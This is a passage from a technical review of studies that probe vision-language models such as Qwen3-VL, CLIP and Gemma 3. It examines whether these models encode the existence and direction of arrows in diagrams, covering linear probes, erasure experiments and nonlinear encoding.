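| Larger CLIP, as released | 99.9% | 72.5% | 50.9% |
| Larger CLIP, after training | 100.0% | 73.5% | 86.0% |

The direction probe uses only pairs of joined nodes and has no "absent" label to lower its score, so 50.9% is clearer evidence of failure than a near-threshold score in the study of Qwen3-VL. The improvement to 86% shows that an encoder of this design can represent direction in a linearly decodable form. Existing encoders evidently didn't learn to do this from ordinary captions.

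Training barely changed the larger model's score for whether two nodes are joined, which is surprising because its encoder had just learned the direction of arrows. Another test suggests that the linear probe missed information in the encoder's output. Terashita and colleagues kept the trained encoder fixed and taught GPT-2, a small language model, to list the arrows from the encoder's output. GPT-2 scored an F1 of 0.966, which is possible only if it detects nearly all the arrows and their directions.

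GPT-2 scored 0.668 with the larger CLIP as released. Finding every arrow and guessing its direction would score about 0.5, so GPT-2 may have recovered some directions that the linear probe missed. However, listing every arrow in both directions would score 0.667. GPT-2 is unlikely to have done this, because the training captions never do, but the score alone doesn't rule it out. Terashita and colleagues attribute the gap between 0.668 and 0.966 to the encoder, because both scores came from the same kind of language model.

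CLIP's weakness most likely comes from its training data. In 2024, Yoshida and colleagues suggested that such data contain few diagrams and even fewer detailed descriptions of them. They later checked the text used to train LLaVA-1.5. The word "arrow" appeared in 0.20% of the 558,128 examples from the first training stage and 0.66% of the 665,298 from the second. A language model used as a judge found descriptions of an arrow's direction in only 161 and 646 of these examples, respectively. These counts do not include the data OpenAI used to train CLIP, LLaVA's vision encoder.

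### Direction becomes readable in the question

In Qwen3-VL, the adapter has almost no effect on probe accuracy. The best-patch accuracies at the input of the language model are nearly identical to those in the last encoder layer. This is evidence that the adapter doesn't lose information about node properties. It is little evidence about arrows, because the probes detected hardly any information about them even before the adapter.

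Probe accuracies at image positions then change little through the layers of the language model, and the probes keep succeeding at the same patches. Qwen3-VL adds extra visual features to the first three of these layers. If those features contain the missing arrow information, a linear probe cannot read it from a single patch.

Information about the arrow appears in the text tokens. For the question "What is the direction of the edge between node A and node B?", probe accuracy rises sharply at the tokens that name the nodes. The question doesn't identify the arrow until "node B". The two counts don't depend on a particular arrow, and probes can read them from the first text token onwards. Probe accuracy for paths stays slightly above the threshold across many layers. The other three models show the same rise at the node names, though it is weaker in LLaVA-1.5 and Gemma 3.

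Part of the difference between image and text positions could come from the probes. Each text token has its own probe, while all the patches in a layer share one that has to work on blank paper as well as arrowheads. But the text tokens before the node names also have their own probes, and these perform much worse on most properties. So the position of the rise is good evidence that the language model gathers information about the named nodes at that point.

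The rise doesn't show how the image positions encode direction. The language model could be combining pieces from different patches, such as the arrowhead and the two letters, or converting a nonlinear signal from a single patch into a simpler form.

On these drawings, linear probes can still read direction from text tokens up to the final layer, but the model answers correctly only 53.9% of the time. Yoshida and colleagues infer that the model's difficulty may be in using this signal. However, a signal at the token for "node B" can't affect the answer unless attention carries it to the last position.

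### Flowcharts give a different picture of the encoder

The revised study repeats the tests with Qwen3-VL on flowcharts adapted from FlowVQA, an existing set of questions about flowcharts. The target is always either the "Return True" box or the arrow between it and the "End" box. Yoshida and colleagues edited the charts to produce the different answers, for example by reversing that arrow. They left out node shape because changing it altered the image size.

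The model's answers were broadly similar to those on lettered graphs. It named the colour of the box correctly 95.3% of the time and the colour of the arrow 78.6% of the time. It did worse on whether an arrow exists, scoring 53.0% compared with 81.2% on the lettered graphs. It scored exactly 50.0% on both direction and paths, and exactly 25.0% on the number of arrows out of the box, which has four possible answers. A model that gives the same answer every time gets exactly these scores on a balanced test. Random guessing would rarely produce all three scores, so the model was probably giving the same answer every time for each of these question types.

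The probes inside the encoder, however, passed the threshold on every property, including direction and paths. Yoshida and colleagues suggest that the text labels, the higher resolution or the more varied layouts could explain why these results differ from those for the lettered graphs. If resolution is the reason, the encoder's weakness with arrows would depend partly on the arrow's size in the image.

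The result could also be an artifact of the test's design. For each property of a box or an arrow, the test set comes from a single flowchart, so the result may depend on one layout. The images also have more patches, which makes it more likely that the best one exceeds the threshold by chance. Finally, Mermaid, the software that drew the charts, arranges boxes and lines according to the arrows between them. Reversing an arrow may therefore have moved other parts of the drawing, giving the probe cues besides the arrowhead.

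The text tokens also differ between the two kinds of diagram. On flowcharts, probes could read an arrow's existence and direction well in the middle layers of the language model, but no longer in the final layer. On lettered graphs, both signals last to the final layer. This difference matches the model's answers about existence, which are good on lettered graphs and poor on flowcharts. It doesn't match the answers about direction, which are close to chance even on lettered graphs.

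### What changed between the two versions

Yoshida and colleagues first published the study in March 2026 as *Nodes Are Early, Edges Are Late*. They concluded that information about edges (the arrows) is not linearly separable in the vision encoder and only becomes linearly separable at the text tokens of the language model. In the revision, *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail*, they emphasise that information about both nodes and edges can be linearly decoded somewhere in the model, even when its answers are wrong.

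The two conclusions are compatible for the lettered graphs. The arrow properties are still near the threshold in the encoder and still become readable at the text tokens, which are part of the model. The flowcharts, which are new in the revision, are the reason to doubt that edges always become readable late.

Qwen3-VL's answers changed more. Accuracy rose from 49.3% to 53.9% on direction and from 69.6% to 81.2% on whether an arrow exists. On the number of arrows, it rose from 21.6%, barely better than guessing, to 83.8%. The model was the same, so the drawings, questions or scoring must have differed.

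In March, the number of arrows looked like the clearest case of a signal the model failed to use, because probes could read it almost everywhere in the encoder while the model's answers were close to chance. With the revised test, the gap between probes and answers mostly disappears. The remaining gap for direction could also depend on the test, because the possible answers are "forward" and "backward", and the model has to work out that "forward" means from the first node named in the question to the second. It could detect the arrow's direction correctly and still choose the wrong word.

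Wording probably isn't the whole explanation, though. Qwen3-VL-8B also did poorly when Guo and colleagues asked it to list the connections in a diagram, a task that doesn't involve those two words.

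## Erasing the decodable signals: which answers break and which do not

A linear probe can predict the colour of node A from patches in Qwen3-VL's vision encoder, but the model might not use those patches when it answers. Yoshida and colleagues tested this by erasing them, and accuracy on questions about the node's colour fell to chance. When they erased the patches that let a probe predict whether an arrow joins A and B, the model's answers about the arrow barely changed. In March 2026 they suggested that the model may rely on nonlinearly encoded information about arrows. Simpler explanations also fit the result, and they moved the suggestion to the limitations section when they revised the study.

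### Erasing whatever a probe can read

In the March version, Yoshida and colleagues took one property at a time and marked every patch where the probe did better than guessing. They averaged the hidden states of the unmarked patches in the same drawing and wrote this average over each marked patch. With k possible answers, μ for the average and h(t) for the hidden state at patch t, the new hidden state is

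h′(t) = μ if acc(t) > 1/k, otherwise h(t)

They applied this erasure to all four sets of vectors that Qwen3-VL's encoder passes to the language model, which come from layers 8, 16 and 24 and the final layer. As a control, they wrote the same average over an equal number of randomly chosen patches.

These are the results for Qwen3-VL 8B, in percent. The last column is accuracy after random erasure minus accuracy after targeted erasure.

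| Property | Patches erased | Accuracy before | After targeted erasure | After random erasure | Specific drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour of A | 19.1 | 91.4 | 11.7 | 83.4 | 71.7 |
| Shape of A | 17.3 | 76.6 | 20.4 | 73.6 | 53.2 |
| Arrows into A | 27.7 | 40.3 | 26.5 | 36.8 | 10.3 |
| Arrows out of A | 22.9 | 34.7 | 27.7 | 34.3 | 6.6 |
| Colour of the arrow between A and B | 16.8 | 57.3 | 32.1 | 53.8 | 21.7 |
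| Style of that arrow | 9.4 | 73.5 | 68.1 | 72.3 | 4.2 |
| Whether there is an arrow | 3.5 | 69.6 | 69.4 | 68.6 | −0.8 |
| Direction of the arrow | 0.6 | 49.3 | 48.8 | 50.3 | 1.5 |
| Path from A to B | 9.0 | 58.3 | 57.0 | 57.1 | 0.1 |
| Nodes labelled A | 89.6 | 40.3 | 25.7 | 31.8 | 6.1 |

The model needs the patches around node A to name the colour. Without them, it was correct 11.7% of the time, slightly below the 12.5% expected from guessing. Removing the same number of random patches lowered its accuracy by only 8 points. The rest of the drawing evidently contained no second copy of the colour that the model could use.

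The erasure removed everything at those patches, so it doesn't show that the model uses the same linear signal as the probe. To show that, Yoshida and colleagues would have to remove only the component of each vector that the probe relies on.

We can't conclude much from several rows of the table. The model was already guessing on direction, so its accuracy could not fall. On paths, its accuracy could fall by only about 8 points. For the number of nodes labelled A, the erasure covered nine tenths of the drawing, and random erasure caused more than half as large a drop in accuracy. The total number of arrows isn't in the table because its probe succeeded at every patch, which left no unmarked patches to average.

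Only the question of whether an arrow exists gave an informative null result. The model scored 69.6% on it, almost 20 points above guessing, and its score did not change when the marked patches were removed.

### The other three models

Qwen2.5-VL 7B gave similar results for nodes. Its accuracy on the colour of A fell from 91.9% to 11.9%, whereas it was 93.4% after random erasure. Gemma 3 4B fell from 69.2% to 35.8% on the same question, although the erasure covered only 7.6% of its patches.

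Qwen2.5-VL is also an exception to the pattern for arrows. Its accuracy on paths fell from 65.0% to 51.0% after targeted erasure but was 69.5% after random erasure. At least in that test, answers about how nodes are connected depended on patches that a linear probe had picked out. The model may have used the number of arrows as a shortcut, as the path probes may have. The effect did not appear in the revised study, where path accuracy was 1.1 points higher after targeted erasure at the language model's input than after random erasure.

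Yoshida and colleagues also argue that Qwen2.5-VL uses information spread across the whole drawing, citing its accuracy on the number of nodes labelled A, which fell from 83.6% to 17.2% after the erasure. But the erasure covered 93% of the patches, and a random erasure of the same size lowered accuracy to 21.0%. We would expect accuracy to collapse under almost any explanation when so little of the drawing is left.

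The figures for LLaVA-1.5 in the March version can't be used. According to the text, erasure lowered accuracy on node colour, but the table shows it rising from 40.5% to 49.6% after 90% of the patches were erased. The table also shows accuracy on the number of arrows into A rising from 34.0% to 71.2%. The text and table agree that accuracy on arrow colour fell, from 38.1% to 16.0%, but random erasure lowered it further, to 13.0%. The LLaVA-1.5 results in the revised study are more plausible. There, targeted erasure at the last encoder layer lowered accuracy on node colour by 8.8 points more than random erasure did.

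### Why answers about the arrow's existence survived

Yoshida and colleagues inferred that the model may rely on nonlinearly encoded information to tell whether an arrow exists. Since the erasure removed everything at the marked patches, that information would have to be at other patches, where the linear probe failed. This is possible, but the experiment gives no direct evidence for it. The null result would be the same if the information were linear and the erasure had missed it.

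The main explanations make different predictions:

| Explanation | Where the information would be | What further tests should find |
|---|---|---|
| Nonlinear encoding | At single patches, in a form linear probes miss | A more flexible probe succeeds at single patches, and erasing those patches lowers accuracy |
| Too few patches erased | At the marked patches and at others like them | Accuracy falls as the erasure extends to more patches near the arrow |
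| Spread over several patches | In a combination of patches, none sufficient alone | A linear probe that takes many patches at once succeeds |
| Duplicated | In full at several places | Erasing one place does nothing, and erasing all of them lowers accuracy |
| Assembled by the language model | As pieces of line at separate patches | Even a flexible probe fails at single patches, but erasing all patches along the line lowers accuracy |

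The most obvious problem is that so few patches were erased. For existence, the erasure covered 3.5% of the drawing. Some of these patches may have passed the threshold by chance, and erasing those is no different from erasing random ones. According to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, the adapter also merges patches in groups of four, as Qwen2.5-VL's does. If the erasure hit only one patch in a group, the other three still contributed to the merged vector.

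The other questions about the arrow support this explanation. The model has to find the same line to give the arrow's colour or style, or to say whether it exists, but the damage was smaller when fewer patches were erased. Targeted erasure removed about half of the model's advantage over guessing for colour (16.8% of patches erased), a fifth for style (9.4%) and none for existence (3.5%). Three questions are too few to establish a trend, and they differ in other ways. A better test would erase the patches marked for the arrow's colour and ask whether the arrow exists. If accuracy then fell, the original null result would be due to the choice of patches.

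Other tasks provide good evidence that models can store information about an object outside the image patches that show it. Tartaglini and colleagues found that information about the points in a scatter plot spreads to more patches in deeper encoder layers, and Cui and colleagues found that the left-to-right order of coloured squares is partly stored in the background. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) reports a similar result inside the language model, from experiments that swapped hidden states between runs on different images, such as a blue banana and a yellow one. Swapping only the last position, a standard technique for text-only models, did not work because the visual information was spread over many image tokens.

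The closest precedent comes from photographs of pairs of household objects. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Isn't Knowing*, asked Qwen2.5-VL 7B to draw a box around an object and, separately, to say whether it was left of, right of, in front of or behind another. They then replaced the object's image tokens with an average and asked again:

| Image tokens erased | Object located correctly | Relation correct | Relation correct after random erasure |
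|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.5% | 96.1% | n/a |
| The object (4.2% of tokens) | 19.6% | 94.8% | 95.4% |
| The object and a one-token margin (6.7%) | 2.6% | 89.7% | 94.5% |

When the erasure covered just the object, the model could no longer locate it but still answered almost every question about the relation. Accuracy on the relation began to fall once the erasure reached the surroundings. The first result closely resembles the null result for arrows, but here enlarging the erased area was enough to lower accuracy, with no change in how the researchers looked for the information. The comparison is limited because the second object was still in place, and its position alone may often suggest the answer. A patch of average vectors could also stand out from its surroundings and so mark where the missing object was.

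Duplication is harder to reconcile with the probe results. If many patches each held a complete, linearly encoded copy of the information, the probe should have succeeded at many patches, and the erasure would have removed those copies. The probe succeeded at few patches, so duplication can explain the null result only if the copies are too weak to pass the threshold or aren't linear.

If the language model assembles the arrow itself, the encoder needs to supply only local facts, such as that a thin line crosses this patch at this angle. No single patch would contain the information that an arrow joins A and B, so any probe should fail there. This fits the finding that arrow information becomes readable at the words of the question that name the two nodes. The model should also need the patches between A and B, which Yoshida and colleagues could test by choosing patches to erase by their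 place in the drawing instead of by probe accuracy.

### A possible fault in the scoring

The null result could also come from the scoring rule, which, taken literally, accepts "not exist" where the right answer is "exist". Every drawing that contains the arrow would then count as correct whichever answer the model gave, and with half the drawings in each class the score would be

score = ½ + ½ p

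where p is the share of drawings without the arrow for which the model answers "not exist". If erasing the patches made an arrow disappear for the model, its answer would change from "exist" to "not exist" and the score would stay the same.

Yoshida and colleagues may have applied a stricter rule than the one they describe. However, the literal rule can't produce a score below 50%, and no existence or path score in the March version is below 50%, before or after erasure, in any of the four models. Scores for direction, where neither answer contains the other, go as low as 45%. This is weak evidence for the literal rule, because a model with some ability would also score above 50%. Rescoring the saved answers with exact matching would settle the question without running the models again.

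### The revised experiment

One of the revised study's three changes is that the replacement vector is now an average over the whole dataset. In the March version, it came from the same drawing, so it could carry information about that drawing, such as the number of arrows, which probes can read even from blank patches. *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (2024) had used a similar replacement, averaged over 50,000 images, to erase objects from photographs.

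Yoshida and colleagues erase hidden states one layer at a time, at three depths of the encoder and three depths of the language model, where they target the image tokens. For Qwen3-VL 8B, the layers are 1, 14 and 27 in the encoder and 0, 18 and 35 in the language model. Their main result is the difference between targeted and random erasure.

Targeted erasure lowered accuracy on the colour and shape of node A and on the colour of the arrow in all four models, both in the encoder and in the language model. For two of the models, these are the differences from random erasure in percentage points:

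| Model and property | Last encoder layer | Language model input | Middle of the language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B: shape of A | −38.0 | −48.2 | −36.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B: colour of the arrow | −14.3 | −25.9 | −27.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B: whether there is an arrow | −1.2 | −2.3 | −1.3 |
| Gemma 3 4B: shape of A | −15.6 | −25.1 | −3.9 |
| Gemma 3 4B: colour of the arrow | +0.5 | −28.8 | −3.0 |
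| Gemma 3 4B: whether there is an arrow | −0.1 | −2.3 | 0.0 |

Gemma 3's results for the colour of the arrow show that a null result in the encoder can be misleading. Erasing the marked patches in the last encoder layer made no difference, as in the March version, where the erasure covered only 0.7% of patches. Just after the adapter, the same procedure lowered performance by 28.8 points. The encoder's output must have contained the information, because the language model has no other source for it. The erasure in the encoder therefore missed information that the model needed, perhaps because the signal was spread over several patches until the adapter gathered it, or because it was nonlinear until the adapter made it linear.

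Some of the zeros in the revised tables may come from cases where nothing was erased. In the middle encoder layer of Qwen2.5-VL, the difference between targeted and random erasure for existence is exactly zero. This would happen if no patch passed the threshold, because neither condition would then change the drawing. It would also happen if every patch passed, because both conditions would then erase the same patches.

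The total number of arrows has this second problem, so Yoshida and colleagues gave it a separate test. They erased only the half of the patches with the highest probe accuracy and compared this with erasing a random half. Qwen3-VL 8B normally answers the question correctly 83.8% of the time:

| Layer | Best half erased | Random half erased |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder, layer 1 | 25.6% | 42.4% |
| Encoder, layer 14 | 51.6% | 66.5% |
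| Encoder, layer 27 | 50.4% | 72.1% |
| Language model, layer 0 | 30.7% | 51.8% |
| Language model, layer 18 | 54.8% | 75.8% |
| Language model, layer 35 | 83.9% | 83.8% |

Erasing the best half of the patches lowered accuracy by 15 to 22 points more, except in the last layer. The model clearly depends more on the patches where the probe does well. It is less certain that the model reads a stored count from them, because they may be the patches that contain the arrows, in which case the erasure removes the things to be counted. This seems likely in the first encoder layer, where patches have exchanged little information. The erasure had no effect in the last language model layer, as expected, because the text positions have already collected the relevant image information by then.

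Erasing one layer at a time can let signals bypass the erasure, which the March design prevented. If the erasure is in Qwen3-VL's last encoder layer, the vectors from layers 8, 16 and 24 still reach the language model intact. Du and colleagues measured how much those extra vectors can compensate for a poor main input. On a task about the orientation of stripes, blurring the whole image lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's score by 50 points, and supplying a sharp image through the extra vectors alone recovered only 8 of them. In the 32-billion-parameter version, it recovered 48. This route is therefore probably minor in the 8-billion-parameter model, although the model might rely on it more for an arrow between two nodes than for stripes.

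Information might also survive in neighbouring layers. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) checked this for interventions that copy hidden states from one run to another. It altered three adjacent layers of Qwen3-VL-4B at once and found the same pattern as with single layers. Neither gap can explain the original null result on existence, because the March erasure covered all four sets of vectors that the encoder passes on.

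An appendix to the revised study gives a new explanation for the null results on existence, direction and paths: accuracy on these questions is already close to guessing, so erasure can't lower it much and can't show what the model uses. This explanation fits Qwen3-VL's accuracy on direction (53.9%) and paths (55.9%), but not on existence, where the model now scores 81.2% and could fall 31 points before reaching chance, unless the scoring rule has inflated that figure.

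The null result on existence therefore remains unexplained. It doesn't favour nonlinear encoding over the alternatives, because the experiment erased only patches that a linear probe had chosen. Erasing every patch along the line from A to B would show whether the model needs that part of the drawing. Finding out how the information is encoded there requires a probe that can also detect nonlinear signals.

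## Whether later layers can read what a linear probe misses

When a linear probe finds no trace of an arrow in the encoder's output, the information may be missing or in a form the probe can't read. Yoshida and colleagues note that linear probes in general can miss nonlinear signals and signals distributed across several positions. Either could explain why erasing the patches that a linear probe had picked out did not impair Qwen3-VL's answers about whether an arrow existed. A nonlinear signal in one patch would mean that the encoder had already combined the relevant facts, whereas the language model would have to find and combine facts that were still in separate patches.

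### What the hypothesis claims

Take a property with two possible values, such as whether an arrow runs from A to B or from B to A, and call it y. Let h(t) be the vector that the encoder outputs at patch t. The hypothesis is that

- the vectors h(1), …, h(n) together determine y;
- no linear probe on any single h(t) predicts y better than chance;
- later layers compute y from these vectors, and the model's answer depends on the result.

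The raw pixels determine y, so the encoder only has to keep enough detail for the vectors to determine it too. Showing that later layers compute y is much harder and requires interventions.

### Four points that no line separates

Suppose a horizontal line joins A and B. Whether the arrow points to A or B depends on which end A is at and which end has the arrowhead. Let u be +1 if A is on the left and −1 if it is on the right. Let v be +1 if the arrowhead is at the right end and −1 if it is at the left end.

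| Node A | Arrowhead | u | v | The arrow runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| left | right | +1 | +1 | from A to B |
| right | left | −1 | −1 | from A to B |
| left | left | +1 | −1 | from B to A |
| right | right | −1 | +1 | from B to A |

Neither fact alone helps determine the answer, because if A is on the left, the arrow is equally likely to run either way. The answer depends only on whether u and v agree, a pattern called exclusive-or. On a graph of u against v, the four cases form a square, with the two "from A to B" cases at diagonally opposite corners.

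A linear probe that receives u and v computes w₁u + w₂v + b and answers "from A to B" if the result is positive. To get the first two rows right, it needs

w₁ + w₂ + b > 0 and −w₁ − w₂ + b > 0

Adding these gives b > 0. The last two rows require

w₁ − w₂ + b < 0 and −w₁ + w₂ + b < 0

which add up to b < 0. No choice of weights satisfies all four conditions.

One hidden layer is enough to solve the problem. Let

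r₁ = max(0, u + v) and r₂ = max(0, −u − v)

The sum r₁ + r₂ is 2 in the first two rows and 0 in the last two, so a probe that checks whether it exceeds 1 is always right. The feed-forward networks in a language model are built from similar units, so a single layer could in principle do the same.

A line can still separate one corner from the other three, which gives 75% accuracy. Standard training doesn't find this solution if all four cases are equally common, because the usual loss is lowest when every weight is zero and the probe gives even odds. But an accidental imbalance in the training drawings could lead training to it. A linear probe that does somewhat better than 50% on direction could therefore be picking up an exclusive-or signal, and anyone who set the threshold at chance would count that signal as linear.

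Some signals that researchers call nonlinear don't meet this definition. *Line of Sight* (Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2025) gives the days of the week in language models as an example of simple information with a nonlinear encoding. The days form a circle, so no single direction runs from Monday to Sunday. But a linear probe has a separate row of weights for each label, and each row can point towards its own day, so the probe can separate all seven.

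### One patch or two

If a single patch holds both u and v, a probe with a hidden layer can recover the direction from that patch. But u and v may be in different patches, for example if one shows the letter A and the other shows the arrowhead. Then no probe on either patch alone can beat chance, however flexible it is. A linear probe on both vectors also fails, because it would have to separate the same four points. Only a probe that has a hidden layer and receives both patches can recover the direction.

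Other kinds of distributed information are easier to read. For example, several patches along a faint line might each contain weak evidence that the line exists. This evidence adds up, so a linear probe on all the patches would do better than a probe on any one of them.

| What the encoder's output contains | Linear probe, one patch | Hidden layer, one patch | Linear probe, two patches | Hidden layer, two patches |
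|---|---|---|---|---|
| u and v in the same patch | chance | succeeds | chance | succeeds |
| u in one patch, v in another | chance | chance | chance | succeeds |
| Weak evidence in each patch that adds up | weak | weak | better | better |

The language model would handle the first two cases differently. If u and v are in the same patch, a feed-forward network can combine them without attention. If they are in different patches, attention has to bring them together first.

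If the language model combined u and v in place, a linear probe at that image position should start to succeed after some layer. In Qwen3-VL, probe accuracy at the image positions hardly changes through the language model, which is evidence against this. But attention could copy both numbers to the words of the question, where direction becomes readable, and a feed-forward network could combine them there. The probe results would look the same if attention fetched u and v from different patches instead of one.

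### When the probe does the work

A common objection to replacing the linear probe with a small neural network is that the network may work out the answer itself. In the arrow example, a probe with a hidden layer succeeds whenever a patch contains u and v, even if the model never combines them. In the extreme case, a large network trained on the raw pixels of every patch would learn to read arrows, but its success would not be evidence about the encoder, because it would be a separate vision model.

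Yang, Jian and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?*, give this as their reason for using linear probes, and their study shows how the problem can arise. The model reads a text-only description of someone turning on the spot, such as "Turn to the right by 270 degrees", and of what the person sees after each turn. It then has to say what they see at the end. Linear probes could read the direction and angle of each turn with over 99% accuracy in most layers, but they were much less accurate on which way the person was then facing. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the probes' accuracy on facing direction rose over the first 20 layers and fell over the last eight.

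Probes with hidden layers were more accurate than linear probes in both Qwen2.5-VL-7B and LLaMA2-7B, an older text-only model. Yang and colleagues don't say by how much, but they report that their conclusions held because probe accuracy was still higher for Qwen2.5-VL-7B than for LLaMA2-7B, and in Qwen2.5-VL-7B it still rose and then fell.

The increase is hard to interpret because a probe with a hidden layer could calculate the new position from the direction and angle, which are both available almost perfectly, whether or not the model had done so. After one turn, right by 90 degrees and left by 270 lead to the same position, while left by 90 and right by 270 lead to the opposite one, so the position is again an exclusive-or of direction and angle. The pattern across layers is more informative than the extra accuracy, because a probe's own ability to calculate is the same in every layer.

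### What control tasks rule out

In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed the control task as a check on flexible probes. The researcher trains a second, identical probe on the same hidden states but with arbitrary labels. If the second probe is as accurate as the first, the first probe's accuracy came from its capacity or from a quirk of the labels. The difference between the two accuracies is the probe's selectivity.

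In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) used this method on text-only models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, making the control labels by shuffling the real ones among the inputs. In one task, the model had to name the usual colour of an object. A probe with a hidden layer placed the right answer among its ten best guesses 82% to 88% of the time, but the same kind of probe trained on the control labels scored 88% to 99%. There are so few common colours that a probe can list the most likely ones without using the input. Without the control, Nadaf would have reported a hidden colour signal in all six models.

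Control tasks don't fully answer the objection, however. Nadaf tested the probes on inputs they hadn't seen in training, where shuffled labels can be predicted only from how common each label is. The control therefore detects guessing from label frequencies, but it doesn't detect a probe that combines facts the model has left separate. In the arrow example, a probe with a hidden layer would score 100% on the real labels and about 50% on shuffled ones, whether or not the model combines u and v.

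The same study is the best available evidence that a model can hold an answer in a form that simple methods miss. Nadaf used function vectors. A function vector is a model's average hidden state on prompts that include worked examples of a task, minus its average on bare questions. Adding this vector to the hidden states can make the model perform the task without any examples. Nadaf also looked for the right answer in the intermediate layers with the logit lens, which applies the model's own output matrix to earlier hidden states. Across 12 tasks and six models, there were ten cases in which adding the vector worked even though the logit lens almost never showed the right answer.

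In five of the ten cases, a probe with a hidden layer could recover the answer from the hidden states. The clearest case was naming the first letter of a word in Gemma 2, where the right letter was among the top ten guesses 8% of the time with the logit lens and 91% with the probe, compared with 35% for the control. In the other five cases, the probe failed too.

This shows that a model's hidden states can contain an answer that its own output matrix can't decode, but not that the answer is encoded nonlinearly, because the logit lens isn't trained on the answers. Nadaf also tried a corrected version, the tuned lens, but it isn't trained on the answers either, and it can only rescale and shift each number separately. A linear probe trained on the same labels as the flexible probe might have matched it.

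### Direct comparisons in encoders

Linear methods are enough for some visual information. Rajaram and colleagues averaged the image tokens inside LLaVA-NeXT, a 7-billion-parameter model, and trained a linear probe to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. The probe did about as well as similar classifiers trained directly on the output of vision encoders. The model also uses linear directions that represent categories, since adding the difference between two categories' average vectors to the image tokens changed its descriptions accordingly. When the researchers shifted a photograph of hay bales towards "pizza", the model described a picnic. But an object's category is a much simpler fact than the direction of an arrow between two named nodes.

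*The Visual Insensitivity Gap* compares how well linear and nonlinear probes can tell 83 images from blurred copies using the output of a CLIP image encoder. A linear probe was right 82% of the time. A kernel probe, which can draw curved boundaries by measuring how similar an image is to each training image, beat it by at most 2 percentage points on any of the five test sets. Each set had 32 or 34 images, so one more correct answer would have added about 3 points. The kernel probe therefore classified no more images correctly than the linear probe on any set.

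The settings made this result almost inevitable. The kernel probe measures the similarity of two vectors x and x′ as

K(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖² / d)

where d is the number of entries in each vector, here 1,024. The study scales its vectors to length 1, so the squared distance between any two is at most 4 and the exponent is never further from zero than 0.004. For such small values, exp(−z) is almost exactly 1 − z. The similarity then reduces to a constant plus 2x·x′/d, which is linear in x. If the kernel probe used the same scaled vectors as the linear one, it was in effect another linear probe. The 82% does show that CLIP encodes blur linearly, but the comparison can't tell us whether a nonlinear probe would find more.

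Garg and Shani (2026), in *When VLMs Destroy What They Know*, made a more useful comparison using CLIP's text encoder, which reads captions, so no images were involved. They wrote captions of up to five sentences, such as "A cup is on a table", and trained probes to identify one of 16 spatial relations from the vector that summarises the caption. They then changed the relation, for example from "on" to "beneath", and checked whether the probe identified the new one. The score is the probe's accuracy minus the 1/16 expected from guessing, so a perfect score is 0.938.

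| Input to the probe | Linear probe | Probe with two hidden layers |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 2 | 0.045 | 0.214 |
| Layer 4 | 0.111 | 0.177 |
| Layer 8 | 0.070 | 0.111 |
| Layer 10 | 0.057 | 0.053 |
| Layer 12 (the last) | 0.066 | 0.086 |
| Word counts, without CLIP | 0.359 | 0.218 |

In the last layer, the nonlinear probe got only about five more of the 242 test captions right than the linear one, so the relation has largely disappeared from the summary vector rather than being encoded there nonlinearly. In layer 2, the nonlinear probe scored almost five times as high as the linear one. But it did no better than on plain word counts, so it may just have been recognising which words the caption contained.

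The bottom row shows that a nonlinear probe can also do worse than a linear one. With about 1,200 training captions, the larger network got much less from the word counts than the linear probe did. A nonlinear probe that fails may have had too little training data.

Garg and Shani also found the information at the position of the relation word, where a linear probe scored 0.930. In this encoder, probing the right position made far more difference than using a more powerful probe.

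### Information that reappears after the encoder

Training a vision-language model can make information in its encoder harder for a linear probe to read. In *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders*, Chen, Frank and Kementchedjhieva (2026) removed the colour from images of 708 kinds of object, then trained linear probes to identify each object and to predict its usual colour, such as yellow for a banana. They tested the colour probes on kinds of object not seen in training, where always choosing the most common colour would be right 14% of the time.

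They applied the probes to the original encoder, to the same encoder after it had become part of a vision-language model, and to the image tokens inside that model's language model. In each case they averaged the vectors over the whole image. These are the accuracies at the best layer:

| Model and task | Original encoder | Encoder after training | Image tokens in the language model |
|---|---|---|---|
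| Molmo: usual colour | 43.9% | 36.8% | 42.7% |
| Molmo: object | 65.0% | 26.2% | 59.7% |
| mPLUG-Owl: usual colour | 43.0% | 30.8% | 40.6% |
| mPLUG-Owl: object | 64.4% | 7.0% | 57.5% |
| PaliGemma: usual colour | 43.3% | 42.9% | 43.2% |
| PaliGemma: object | 73.3% | 71.5% | 69.9% |

In mPLUG-Owl, a linear probe could identify only 7.0% of objects from the trained encoder's vectors but 57.5% from the language model's. The encoder's vectors must therefore have contained information that the probe missed. A check with blank images confirmed that the recovered signal depends on the picture. Most of the improvement in object recognition had already occurred at the adapter's output, before the language model.

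This is the clearest demonstration that later parts of a model can use information that a linear probe on the encoder misses. It fits either form of the hypothesis, because the probes worked on averages over all patches. The adapter may have decoded a nonlinear signal, or it may have picked out a few informative patches whose signal was lost in the average, since mPLUG-Owl's adapter uses attention to collect information from the image. A more mundane explanation is that training shrank a linear signal relative to everything else in the vectors. The probes' training penalises large weights, which would make such a signal hard for them to amplify, whereas the adapter could learn to do so. Chen and colleagues note that a nonlinear probe might recover more from the encoder, but they did not try one.

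PaliGemma is the exception because its encoder lost almost nothing. Its adapter is a single linear layer, which can't decode a nonlinear signal, and this may have led the encoder to keep its output in a linear form. But PaliGemma also started from a different encoder, SigLIP, and three models are too few to tell which difference matters.

### An experiment that could separate the two forms

None of these comparisons involves arrows. Yoshida and colleagues used only linear probes on single positions and left other kinds to future work. Terashita and colleagues came closest to a nonlinear probe for arrows when they trained GPT-2, a small language model, to list the arrows from CLIP's output. GPT-2 could use the whole output, so it would have succeeded with either form of encoding.

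A better test would compare linear probes with probes that have a hidden layer, training each to read an arrow's direction from one patch and from two. If the researcher always supplies the patch at A's end of the line, that choice reveals where A is, and the probe only has to check for an arrowhead. To avoid this, the researcher could always supply the patches at the left-hand node and the left-hand end of the line, whichever letter the node has. One patch then shows whether A is on the left and the other shows whether the arrowhead is, but neither alone gives the arrow's direction.

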